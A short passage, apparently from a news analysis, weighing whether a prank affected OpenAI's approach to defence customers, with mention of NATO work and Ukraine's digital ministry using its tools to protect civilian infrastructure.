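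The morning after this announcement, RIA Novosti reported that the pranksters hoped OpenAI would be less zealous. OpenAI was evidently still interested in defence customers, but it had planned the NATO work long before, so the announcement is poor evidence of how the prank affected the company. Any new caution would more likely show in what OpenAI refused to offer Ukraine's defence ministry, and the company would have little reason to publish a refusal. In Zorz's account of the announcement, the only Ukrainian user is the digital ministry, and the purpose is still to protect civilian infrastructure.
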